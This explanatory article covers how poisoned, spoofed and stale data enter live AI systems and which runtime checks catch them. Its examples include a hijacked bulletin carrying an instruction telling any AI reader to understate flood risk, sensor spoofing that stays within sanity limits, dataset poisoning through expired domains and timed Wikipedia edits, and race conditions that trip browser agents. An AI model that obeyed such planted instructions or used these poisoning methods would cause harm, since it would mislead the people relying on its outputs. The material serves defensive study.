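# How poisoned, spoofed and stale data enter AI systems after testing, and the runtime checks that can catch them

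## What testing before release shows about data, and what it cannot show

Most AI systems depend on data that arrive after testing ends. A bank's fraud detector scores payments as customers make them, and a chatbot with a search tool may quote a web page that changed an hour ago. Even a system that passed every check before release can therefore receive bad data. The data may be poisoned (planted by an attacker), spoofed (sent by a false source) or stale (once true but now out of date). Operators can respond with runtime checks, which test data in the live system before or while the model uses them. How much these checks need to catch depends on what the earlier tests did not cover.

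### The data pipeline

A data pipeline is the chain of steps that collects data, transforms it and passes it to a model. In an imagined flood-warning service for a river town, twelve gauges along the river measure the water level every 15 minutes. A regional water authority publishes the readings, along with written bulletins about weather, dam releases and road closures. One model estimates the chance that the river will flood the town within six hours, and a language model drafts the warning using passages from the bulletins.

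| Stage | What happens | In the flood-warning service |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Something in the world produces data | Gauges measure the river; the authority's staff write bulletins |
| Ingestion | The system receives the data | The service fetches readings and bulletins from the authority's server |
| Transformation | Code cleans the data and computes features, the values that a model takes as input | Code converts centimetres to metres and computes each gauge's rise over three hours |
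| Storage | The system keeps the results until the model needs them | Features go into a table; bulletins go into a retrieval store, a searchable collection that supplies a language model with passages at the time of a question |
| Model | The model turns inputs into an output | The forecast model gives a flood probability; the language model drafts a warning |
| Action | A person or a program acts on the output | Above a probability of 60%, the service texts the residents |

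An error can enter at any stage before the model, often without causing a crash. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study based on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, describes this as silent failure, in which the system makes wrong decisions and leaves no error log. If the conversion to metres runs twice, a river level of 3.4 metres becomes 3.4 centimetres, and the flood-warning service sends no warning. The symptom usually appears several steps after its cause, as *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) points out, so the missing warning would not lead an engineer straight to the conversion code.

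### Staging and production

Before release, a team runs its system in staging, a test environment that resembles the live one. Production is the live environment, where the system's outputs have real effects. Increment's article *Center stage* gives a common shorthand: "Staging is like prod but without customers." *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a production system by its live or operational data and by its effects on users, software and organisational decisions. The flood service writes its warnings to a log in staging and sends them to people's phones in production.

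Engineers typically walk through the main interactions in staging, check that the right events arrive with the right fields, fix what is broken and start again, according to The Next Web's *Why data quality matters when working with data at scale* (2026). Some teams test on production data. Yelp's *Revenue Automation Series* (2025) describes a staging pipeline that ran on production data in parallel with the production pipeline so that the results could be compared. This comparison exposes a code change that alters the output, but it does little to catch a fault in the source, because both pipelines receive the same wrong figure and their results agree.

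### Poisoned, spoofed and stale inputs

A poisoned input is data that an attacker has planted or altered so that a model learns or does something wrong. Suppose someone breaks into a water authority employee's account and adds a sentence to a real bulletin, instructing any AI system that reads it to describe the flood risk as low. The bulletin is then poisoned even though it comes from a genuine source. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *data poisoning* more narrowly in its glossary, covering only attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The wider sense is closer to that in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies. Its table of the AI lifecycle lists maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage from data collection to daily operation.

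A spoofed input falsely appears to come from a trusted source or from the physical world. For example, someone spoofs gauge 7 by using its identifier to send the authority's server a level of 1.2 metres when the river there is at 3.4 metres. NIST's entry for *spoofing* gives a network-security meaning, faking the sending address of a transmission, and a broader meaning that includes impersonation and mimicry.

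Stale input was once correct but no longer describes the present, and it can occur without an attack. If gauge 7 loses its mobile connection at two in the morning and the server keeps returning the last reading, the service continues to calculate with a level of 1.2 metres while the water rises.

One piece of data can fall under more than one of these headings, because the terms describe different properties. Poisoning depends on someone's purpose, spoofing on where the data really come from, and staleness on when they were true. An attacker could record a genuine reading from gauge 7 on a dry Tuesday and send it again, with a new time stamp, during Thursday's storm. The reading is stale because it describes Tuesday, and spoofed because it passes for a live signal. It also meets the definition of poisoned input, because the sender means to mislead the forecast. This combination is plausible,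 since MITRE's *Spoofing*, an entry on attacks against spacecraft, lists both time tags and sensor measurements among the things that adversaries forge.

### A clean staging test

Suppose the team tests the flood-warning service in April. It copies 103,680 readings from January to March out of the authority's archive (12 gauges, 96 readings a day, 90 days) and adds 200 bulletins. The rules require every reading to carry a gauge identifier and a time, to show a level between 0 and 8 metres, and to differ by at most 1 metre from the reading before it. Every bulletin must come from the authority's web address. All the readings and bulletins pass. The team then replays a flood from February, and the service drafts a correct warning four hours before the time the water reached the first street.

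A passed test before release shows that a particular sample, taken from one source by one path at one time, met the team's rules. This rules out many ordinary coding mistakes. But the rules check form and plausibility, so a river level reading of 2.1 metres passes even if the river was actually at 5 metres.

Even for rule-breaking, the result is weaker evidence than the large number of readings suggests. If a share *p* of all readings breaks the rules, the chance of drawing *n* readings with no bad ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 103,680 clean readings, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 reading in 35,000 breaks a rule. The gauges produce 1,152 readings a day, so there could still be about one bad reading a month.

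The calculation also assumes that every reading is drawn independently from the same population as the readings that will arrive in production. Readings from one gauge are not independent, because a failing sensor produces a long run of errors. The sample contains no summer thunderstorms, which the production data may include. An attacker chooses what to send, so malicious messages are not random draws from any population.

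### Four differences in production

Production can differ from the test in its timing, the path the data take, the range of cases, and whether someone is adapting to the rules.

A live reading starts to age as soon as it is measured, and a web page or file can change between being checked and being used (the check-to-use gap). *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) contrasts testing, which typically happens at discrete points before deployment under controlled scenarios, with monitoring, which runs continuously on live data. The Next Web article describes a scenario in which, months after a clean staging test, a server change makes an event fire at an earlier step, with a different value in a key field. Nobody flags the change as one that affects data, and the pipeline keeps running for weeks or months before someone notices that a metric looks flat. The NSA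 guidance calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model. It lists drift, a change over time in the statistical make-up of incoming data, as a risk only from deployment onward.

The path the data takes also differs between staging and production. In staging, the flood readings came from an archive. In production, each one crosses a mobile network and the authority's server, and either can delay or alter it. The archive may also be cleaner than the live feed, if the authority's staff corrected errors before filing the readings. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners who had put machine-learning prototypes into production, and several of their accounts concern the path. One explained that the distributed production system may have a different version of Python from the developer's machine, so code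 that works locally can fail there. Another recalled a change to a database query inside a pipeline, at a company where developers had deliberately kept some decisions from the operations team to reduce coordination. The change caused no visible failure, but the practitioner estimated that the damage could have come close to millions of euros, and the company later added automated alerts.

In the same interviews, practitioners described how they try to widen the range of cases they test before release. Two wrote generators that simulate the characteristics of production data, and used the mock data to test single pieces of code. Engineers test the assembled system with real data in a dedicated test environment. Two others tested models on samples with week-by-week shifts, to simulate the drift they had observed in production. One of these two began with popular regions, then moved to a whole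 country and eventually to a continent. Another practitioner filtered claims by policy level, amount and disease to find inputs the model could not handle reliably.

Practitioners consistently told Shome and colleagues that there is no substitute for validating a model in production. Synthetic data cannot reproduce the scale and distribution of live data, and tests before release cannot fully reproduce how real users behave. This evidence is the testimony of 13 people, all based in Europe, whom the researchers found through their own networks and social media between December 2024 and March 2025. It does not show how often staging misses faults. Validation in production is also better suited to finding bad models than bad data. One practitioner relied on A/B tests, which serve different versions of a model to different users and compare the outcomes. If gauge 7 sends a false level, both versions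 of the flood forecast receive it, so the comparison between them looks normal.

Unlike the weather, an attacker can adapt to the service's rules. Someone who knows that a reading may differ from the last by at most 1 metre can lower the apparent river level by half a metre every 15 minutes. Within an hour the river seems to have fallen from 3.4 metres to 1.4, and no reading has broken a rule. MITRE describes the same weakness on spacecraft, where many control loops assume that data are authentic once they pass basic sanity checks. A larger staging sample would not help, because the attacker chooses the input after the team has chosen the rules. Shome and colleagues catalogue 23 engineering changes between prototype and production, but few of them deal with hostile senders. The closest is an alert that works only at runtime and is triggered when a model approves fewer claims automatically,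 which may indicate a rise in fraud.

### The faults that appear at runtime

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies on monitoring live systems, 100 from the formal literature and 36 from gray literature such as blogs and tool documentation. They argue that testers cannot assess every scenario because machine learning is non-deterministic. They describe five kinds of fault. The model's performance may decay, often through drift or a change in how inputs relate to the right answer. Data may arrive corrupted, in the wrong format or with missing values, because nobody set constraints on the input or because the pipeline has a bug. Parts of the pipeline may fail outright. Inputs may be out-of-distribution, or unlike those in the training set, a category in which they group malicious inputs with novel cases and random noise. The system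 may also violate safety, fairness or privacy.

This grouping fits the three kinds of bad input poorly. A malicious input is out of distribution only if it looks unusual, and the replayed Tuesday reading looks normal. Stale data have no heading of their own. The research is also uneven. Decay in performance is the most cited reason for monitoring (28% in the gray literature, 13% in the formal), while data-quality problems and attacks on security and privacy reach 5% at most. The review also excludes large language models, so it doesn't cover the flood service's retrieval store. Practice is similarly uneven. In five of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held on observability, teams tracked measures of the features reaching the model, such as the share of missing values. A team tracked attributes of the stored features, such as the freshness of a table, in only one group.

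Different causes can produce the same symptom. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* gives the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave, and whose logs suddenly show fewer page visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale, or a silent change in the data's format combined with stale features could explain the drop. Depending on the cause, the engineer should wait, retrain the model or repair the pipeline, but the engineer cannot identify the cause from the visit count alone.

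In staging, the flood team could grade its service because it knew when the February flood had come. In production, the team learns the correct answer only after the warning should have gone out, if it learns it at all. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of such ground truth as a barrier to monitoring. Runtime checks must therefore rely mostly on indirect signs of whether data is sound. Few researchers have tested their methods in live conditions. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled settings, and nine evaluate the monitoring in live production.

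## Faults in the live data path, and checks on form and range

Bad data often reaches a live system by accident. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that machine-learning datasets at Meta can have tens of thousands of features, and that engineering bugs have almost always corrupted some of them. Automatic checks are well suited to faults that change the form of the data, for example by leaving a column empty or pushing a value out of range.

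### How the live path comes to differ from the tested one

Suppose the water authority in the flood example switches its feed from centimetres to millimetres. The service still divides by 100, so a river at 3.4 metres appears as 34 metres, and the rule that levels must lie between 0 and 8 metres rejects the reading. If the authority switches to metres instead, the service converts 3.4 metres to 0.034 metres, which is within the range. The rule against jumps of more than 1 metre would reject that reading because the level seems to have dropped by over 3 metres. But on a dry day with the river at 0.9 metres, the level would seem to drop to 0.009 metres, a change of less than 1 metre, and the reading would break neither rule.

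Programs also fill gaps with default values such as 0 or −1. Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* retells an example based on a real outage at Google, where a model was retrained every day on the previous day's queries. A remote call that fetched one feature began to fail for part of the data and returned the error code −1. The feature was an integer, so −1 looked like a normal value. The model then trained on the error codes and performed worse on the affected part of the data.

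Duplicated rows can distort a feature even when every row is correct. If the flood service computes the three-hour rise by subtracting the reading 12 rows back, and a network fault delivers each reading twice, 12 rows cover only an hour and a half. A river rising steadily by 0.2 metres an hour then seems to have risen 0.3 metres in three hours instead of 0.6.

Finally, a team may use different code to compute a feature for training and for live use. Suppose gauge 7 reports 1.2 metres at 1:45, nothing at 2:00 and 1.6 metres at 2:15. The training code, which works from the archive, fills the gap with the midpoint, 1.4 metres. The live code cannot do this at 2:00 because the next reading does not exist yet, so it repeats 1.2. The model is therefore trained on smoother data than it receives in production.

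### A hospital model on two data paths

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how much such differences reduced one medical model's performance. Each day, the model estimates the risk that a patient at University of Michigan Health will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that can spread in hospitals. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no features, trained on admissions from 2013 to 2017. The researchers first tested it on records from a research data warehouse, which typically received data a day to a week after staff entered them. That was too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a second path that delivered current medications, vital signs and locations within eight hours. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored patients through this live path, and the researchers did not show the scores to clinicians.

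The model did slightly worse than it had on warehouse data from the year before. But both the year and the data path had changed, and either could have been the cause. To separate them, the researchers later extracted the 2020–21 data again, this time through the warehouse. This gave them three results for the same model:

| Data | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
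| 2019–20, warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live path | 0.767 | 0.189 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen infected patient than for a randomly chosen uninfected one. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an infection and 0 for none.

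The first two rows differ only in the year and the last two only in the path, so the total loss splits into two parts:

total loss = (loss from the change of year) + (loss from the change of path)

AUROC fell by 0.011 overall. The model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, a gain of 0.005, but the live path caused a loss of 0.016. The Brier score worsened mainly because of the change of year, which accounted for a loss of about 0.023, compared with 0.003 from the path. The paper's abstract attributes the gap mainly to infrastructure, which fits the AUROC but not the Brier score.

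The AUROC result is also uncertain. Only 188 patients in the second year developed the infection, and the 95% confidence interval for the total AUROC loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056. Neither the total loss nor the loss from the data path was statistically significant. The study covers one model at one hospital, but any team that can extract data for the same period through both paths can repeat the method.

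Ötles and colleagues then compared the two versions of the second year's data value by value and found that 77% of the features differed at least once, though only 20% differed in more than 1% of patient-days. Most of the differences had little effect, and the risk scores from the two paths had a correlation of 0.9. The scores differed by more than 0.5 in 46 hospital stays, 41 of which included many days on which the live pipeline had failed to run. Differences in patients' medication histories hurt the model's performance most. Replacing only those features with the warehouse versions raised the live AUROC for the first half of the study from 0.769 to 0.787.

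Some differences between the live and archived data came from the processing code. The two paths transformed the same patient location codes differently, which the team could fix by using the same processing code in both. Other differences arose because hospital records change after staff enter them. A flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal may appear up to a day after the result, and doctors often cancel or update medication orders. The researchers therefore replaced medication orders with records of the doses patients received, which arrive later but change less. Because the warehouse holds the later corrections, a test on archived data can overstate a model's accuracy even if the live path has no bug.

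### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which indicates whether a program or a person sent it. The model's features are listed in a file, which a database query rebuilt every five minutes. Cloudflare sent the file across its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot. Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail how this file brought down much of the network.

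At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. Until then, users who requested a list of columns saw only those in the default database. After the change, they also saw the columns of the underlying tables in a second database. The query that built the feature file filtered by table name but not by database, so it began to return duplicates, and the file roughly doubled in size.

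Cloudflare's traffic-routing software reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use. The bad file contained more than 200, and Cloudflare's account does not explain how doubling 60 features could produce that many. The code that checked the limit did not handle the error, so the program crashed, and from about 11:28 visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

The engineers took a long time to find the cause, partly because the fault came and went. Cloudflare was applying the permission change to the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the cluster ran it. Every five minutes the network might recover or fail again. The engineers suspected a large attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, went down by coincidence. At 13:05 they routed two services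 around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped the system from producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had installed an earlier version of the file across the network. Most services then recovered, and the last returned to normal at 17:06.

Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. This silent failure was harder to notice than an error page.

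A range check therefore detected the fault, but only at the last step, on machines all over the network, in code that could not reject the file and keep the previous one. A rule against duplicate feature names, applied where the query built the file, would probably have stopped the fault there. A staging test using the old permissions would have found nothing wrong. Cloudflare's first listed remedy was to treat configuration files it generates itself with the same suspicion as files from users.

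InfoQ (2026) reported that a second outage, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. It too followed a configuration change. In its follow-up plan, Cloudflare said both changes had reached the entire network in seconds without passing through test gates, and that it would release configuration in stages, as it does software. The company also planned to replace code that fails outright when a file is corrupt or out of range, according to a statement quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May 2026 that the repair programme was complete and included Snapstone, a new tool for safer configuration changes.

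### Rules in a schema

Automatic data validation applies checks like these to every batch of data. Google's system is a common point of comparison for later ones. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), written by the system's developers, argues that data deserve the same care as the algorithm. According to Colyer, hundreds of product teams used the system to check several petabytes of data a day across more than 700 pipelines.

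The system's core is a schema, a list of the properties that each feature should have. A schema for the flood service might include these rules:

| Rule | Requirement | A fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The batch has a level column | The authority renames the column |
| Type | Each level is a number | The server sends "n/a" |
| Range | Each level is between 0 and 8 metres | The feed switches to millimetres |
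| Category | Gauge status is "normal", "repair" or "offline" | The authority adds the status "test" |
| Completeness | At least 95% of expected readings are present | A mobile network fails |
| Uniqueness | Each gauge has one reading per time | The server sends readings twice |

In Google's system, one component computes statistics for each new batch and another compares them with the schema. If a rule fails, the system alerts the engineer on call. The system drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers then edit it, review changes and keep old versions, as they would with code. When a new category appears, the system prompts an engineer to decide whether to add it to the permitted list. This saves work, but a hurried engineer can approve a faulty value. A schema drafted from data that already contain −1 error codes may also allow −1 as a normal value.

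A third component tests the training code by generating artificial data that satisfy the schema and running the code on them for a few steps. If the code takes the logarithm of a feature that the schema describes only as an integer, the artificial data will soon include a zero or a negative number, for which the logarithm is undefined, and reveal that the code assumes positive values. About 6% of these test runs found an error. Colyer also reports that teams fixed most of the anomalies the system detected over 30 days. This suggests that the alerts were useful, but does not show how many faults the system missed.

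### Comparing batches, and comparing training with live data

Some faults are visible only when two sets of data are side by side. The −1 in Google's outage was a valid integer, but it had suddenly become more common. Google's system compares how often each value occurs in two batches. If *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the shares of value *v* in the two batches, the distance between the batches is the largest change for any single value:

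*d* = max |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

If the share of gauges marked "offline" rises from 1% to 9%, and no other status's share changes by more, *d* is 0.08. An engineer can set a limit in plain terms, such as a change of at most one percentage point in any value's share. The alert also shows which value's share changed most, which in Google's outage would have been −1. Other distribution tests measure change differently and have their own problems with false alarms.

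The same system compares training data with serving data, the inputs a model receives when it makes live predictions. It logs a sample of the live inputs, matches each one to the corresponding training row and compares the two feature by feature. For the flood service, it would match gauge 7 at 2:00 in both sets and find 1.4 metres in one and 1.2 in the other. Colyer gives a subtler example, a feature that counts the clicks a page has received so far. If the training code fetches the count later than the live code did, the number may be higher even though both programs work correctly.

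Matching rows this way exposes differences in code and timing. It can't expose a wrong value that entered both sets from the same source.

### Precision and recall at Meta

Shankar and colleagues describe a system that Meta began building when it already had schema checks. They call such checks "necessary but not sufficient", because most pipelines had some and still suffered many data corruptions. Meta also tested each retrained model on held-out data before release. But those data came from the same recent period as the training data and were probably corrupted in the same way, so a bad model could pass.

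Meta first encouraged engineers to set an alert for any feature whose completeness, the share of values that are not missing, fell by more than 30%. The alerts were wrong so often that engineers silenced them. A useful system needs both high recall, the share of real failures that trigger an alert, and high precision, the share of alerts that point to real failures. If 10 days contain bad data and a system flags 18 days, including 9 of the bad ones, its recall is 90% and its precision is 50%. Meta's team compared methods by their precision at the alert threshold that gave 90% recall.

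Their method, GATE, first reduces each day's data to a summary. For every feature it records six statistics, such as completeness, the mean and the number of distinct values. It then expresses each statistic as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its average over the previous seven days:

*z* = (today's value − seven-day average) / seven-day standard deviation

If a feature's completeness averages 99% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and today it is 97%, then *z* is −4.

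Next, GATE groups features that tend to move together and averages the sizes of their z-scores within each group. A video app might have separate features for whether someone watched for one, two or five seconds. A single bug would affect all of them, and grouping them can produce one alert instead of many. Finally, GATE compares the day's summary with the most similar normal days in the past and raises an alert if even those are too different. An ordinary Saturday can then match earlier Saturdays, even if it is very different from Friday.

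The team tested GATE on two Instagram datasets from the summer of 2022, each covering about a month and at least 20,000 features. The baseline was an earlier method that also compares daily summaries. At 90% recall, GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times the baseline's on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. When precision was averaged over many thresholds, the baseline did slightly better on the second dataset, where failures were unusually common.

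These ratios come from few events, because each day counts as one case and the first dataset contained only about 5 to 10 bad days, depending on how severe a failure had to be. The labels are also indirect. The researchers counted a day as bad if the model's error rose, its probabilities became unreliable or users clicked much less, and some of those days could reflect a real change in behaviour rather than a data fault.

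In one case, GATE also helped engineers trace a drop in a model's performance that several days of work had not explained. The model had over 10,000 features, most with at least one unusual statistic. Many features in GATE's most anomalous group had audio-related names, which pointed to an audio bug. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), a conference version of the work, cites earlier research in which most engineering teams ignored data-validation alerts, partly because they could not tell from the alerts what to do.

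GATE checks a day's data before a model retrains on them. By then, the existing model has used the data to make predictions. The check can keep faulty data from affecting the next model, although blocking too many updates makes the model stale.

More recent work checks data closer to the moment of use. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, argue that Google's validation works in batches and is not optimised for real-time use. Their system combines measures such as completeness, consistency and timeliness into one quality score for incoming data. Engineers set the minimum acceptable score, and a separate test triggers retraining when the data change. In the one industrial process reported, vacuum pumping at a steel manufacturer, the system improved the model's performance by 12% and cut the time per prediction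 by three quarters.

### Damage that cleaning leaves behind

Many pipelines fill gaps automatically during data cleaning, for example by replacing a missing value with the column's average or predicting it from the other columns. Researchers often test these methods by deleting values at random, but real gaps follow patterns. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For 91% of those columns, they could use the other columns to predict which values would be missing, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that ranges from 0 to 1) above 0.9.

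The program SAVAGE searches for the pattern of data errors that harms a pipeline most. The user chooses a type of error and a limit, such as missing values in at most 10% of rows. SAVAGE starts with conditions on a single column, such as a range of ages, and corrupts training rows that meet each condition. It then runs the whole pipeline, including the data cleaning, and measures how well the resulting model performs. It keeps the most harmful conditions, adds another column to each and repeats the process. For every condition, a second search adjusts details such as the exact age limits and the share of matching rows to corrupt.

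With most cleaning methods, missing values in less than 10% of a single column were enough to lower the AUROC of a logistic regression by more than 0.05. At 30%, the loss usually exceeded 0.15, although it was smaller with some methods on a credit-card dataset and with all methods on a dataset of police stops. In another comparison, errors chosen by SAVAGE lowered the AUROC to 0.58, while the worst of 100 random corruptions of 10% of the data left it at 0.85.

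The largest contrast came from 905 medical records used to predict type 2 diabetes. With complete data, the model had an F1 score of 0.95. SAVAGE found that the most harmful gaps were in the records of people who had diabetes but no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. When 30% of rows had missing values, this pattern reduced F1 to 0.36, while patterns other researchers had designed by hand reduced it only to 0.87. Such gaps can arise in practice because doctors may order fewer tests for patients who look healthy. The model then has little evidence about people who are ill but appear to be at low risk.

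These results describe a worst case, because SAVAGE can try many patterns and keep the one that does the most damage. They don't show how often such patterns occur. SAVAGE also targets training data, whereas a gap in a live input affects a prediction directly. It tests whether cleaning repairs the damage, not whether an alert would detect it. A rule requiring 95% completeness would flag a column with 30% of its values missing. A 10% gap would not have triggered Meta's original alert, but Zhu and colleagues show that a gap of that size can do measurable harm.

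Missing rows are even harder to notice, because the remaining rows can be complete and valid. SAVAGE removed selected rows, up to a 25% limit, from a dataset for predicting which employees will resign. The AUROC fell below 0.45, which is worse than guessing, with every cleaning method tested.

### A false reading that passes every rule

A fault can also leave every row in place and every value plausible. Suppose a technician replaces the sensor at gauge 7 and mounts it 0.9 metres too high. The sensor works out the water level from the pressure of the water above it, so every reading is 0.9 metres too low. The river is at 3.4 metres, but the gauge reports 2.5.

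The reading has the right identifier and time, is a number between 0 and 8, and differs from the previous reading by less than 1 metre. No rows are missing or duplicated. The day's average for gauge 7 is lower than yesterday's, but no lower than on many days when the river falls. The training data and the live log agree, because both contain 2.5. Someone would have to compare gauge 7 with its neighbours or measure the river by hand to discover the error.

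## Web pages, files and tools that change after they were checked

Gauge readings reach the flood-warning service as values, so a rule can test exactly what the model will use. Many other inputs arrive as an address or a name that the system looks up later. Suppose the service checks the text of a new bulletin at 6:00 but records only its web address in a list of approved pages. When the language model opens that address at 6:20 to draft a warning, it reads whatever the page contains then, even if the text has changed since the check.

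Security engineers call this gap a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Operating systems had it long before AI agents did, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Atomicity for Agents*. For example, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open a file, then opens the file by its path. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one between these two steps, the program opens a file the user has no right to see.

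### Expired domains in image datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit the gap between when training data is checked and when it is downloaded. Storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute a very large dataset as image files. Instead, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and every user downloads the images separately. The list stays fixed, but the images can change, so the maintainer and a later user may see different pictures at the same address. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this difference.

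An attacker can take control of a web address without breaking into the site, because domain names lapse when their owners stop paying and anyone can then buy them. Researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets and priced the expired ones. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). For $1,000, the share was at least 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, and older datasets tended to be more exposed. (An updated table in their paper covers 13 datasets and gives minimum shares from 0.01% to 0.61%.) COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because some of its domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

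Controlling such a small share of a dataset can be enough to poison a model trained on it. The attacker cannot edit the captions but can choose which captioned images to replace. To make a model label a certain photograph as a lemon, for example, the attacker finds captions that mention lemons and replaces their images with versions of the photograph. Carlini and colleagues simulated such attacks on their own copy of LAION-400M, using a model that learns to match images with text. When they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the target image the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make an image filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe and succeeded in over 90% of attempts.

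The researchers also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had done so. In the dataset they examined most fully, the closest thing to poisoning was a domain reseller whose site returned an advertisement for every image request.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

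Someone who cannot take over a page may still be able to alter it for a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but AI developers usually train on snapshots rather than on the live site. If a malicious edit is present when the snapshot program reaches an article, it stays in that snapshot even after an editor removes it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

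It depends on knowing when the program will reach the article. English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and published their progress. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a nearly constant speed. An attacker could therefore estimate the time *t* at which the new snapshot would reach an article from its start time *t*₀ and from the same two times in the previous snapshot, *t*′ and *t*₀′:

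*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*′ − *t*₀′)

If the last snapshot reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after it began, the next one will take about as long to reach it. Most of the researchers' predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

A malicious edit is most likely to end up in the snapshot if it is made just before the snapshot is taken, when editors have little time to undo it. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The researchers, who made no edits themselves, used these figures to estimate that an attacker with the best timing could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from under 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. Their assumptions about timing were cautious, but they left out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

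### Agents that act on live pages and files

Months can pass between checking training data and using it. For an AI agent, a language model that takes actions through software tools, the gap lasts seconds, but there is a new one at almost every step. For example, an agent might see a free hour at 3 p.m. on a calendar, and a colleague might take that hour before the agent books a meeting.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a set of 66 such tasks, TOCTOU-Bench, covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks contained a possible gap, in which one tool call reads something and a later call assumes that it has not changed. They then tried three defences with the model GPT-4o:

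- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and only 14% in the agent's actual plans.
- Fusing two risky calls into one tool removed the model's thinking time between them and cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

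Together, the defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs across 66 tasks. The paper does not explain why only 12% of runs contained a vulnerable sequence when 55 of the plans did. The researchers also counted opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks, so the shorter gap is the more informative result.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 tasks, nine on pages the researchers had built and five on real websites. The built pages changed on a fixed schedule while the agent was deciding what to do. The researchers kept the instructions simple so that a failure would point to the change rather than to a misunderstanding.

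| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy at up to $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The layout results depended on how an agent clicks. The seven agents that failed aimed at a position on the screen, so they clicked whatever had moved there. The other three selected an element in the page's code, such as a link, and the click either reached that element or failed. Selecting an element did not help when the price changed, because the "buy" button was still the correct one to click.

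The researchers then added a last-moment check to one of the agents. While the model plans, two standard browser functions record changes to the page's text, structure and layout. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. This agent failed in all 14 cases without the check, but never failed in ten attempts at each case with it. A written warning to be careful about page updates made no difference, since the model still planned first and acted later.

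The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. The result shows only that the agent avoided the wrong action. It may not have finished the task; for example, a user whose password has expired is still not logged in. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent. The browser records only changes that reach the page, so the check misses a price that has risen on the shop's server but not yet on the screen.

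### Pages that differ for people and AI systems

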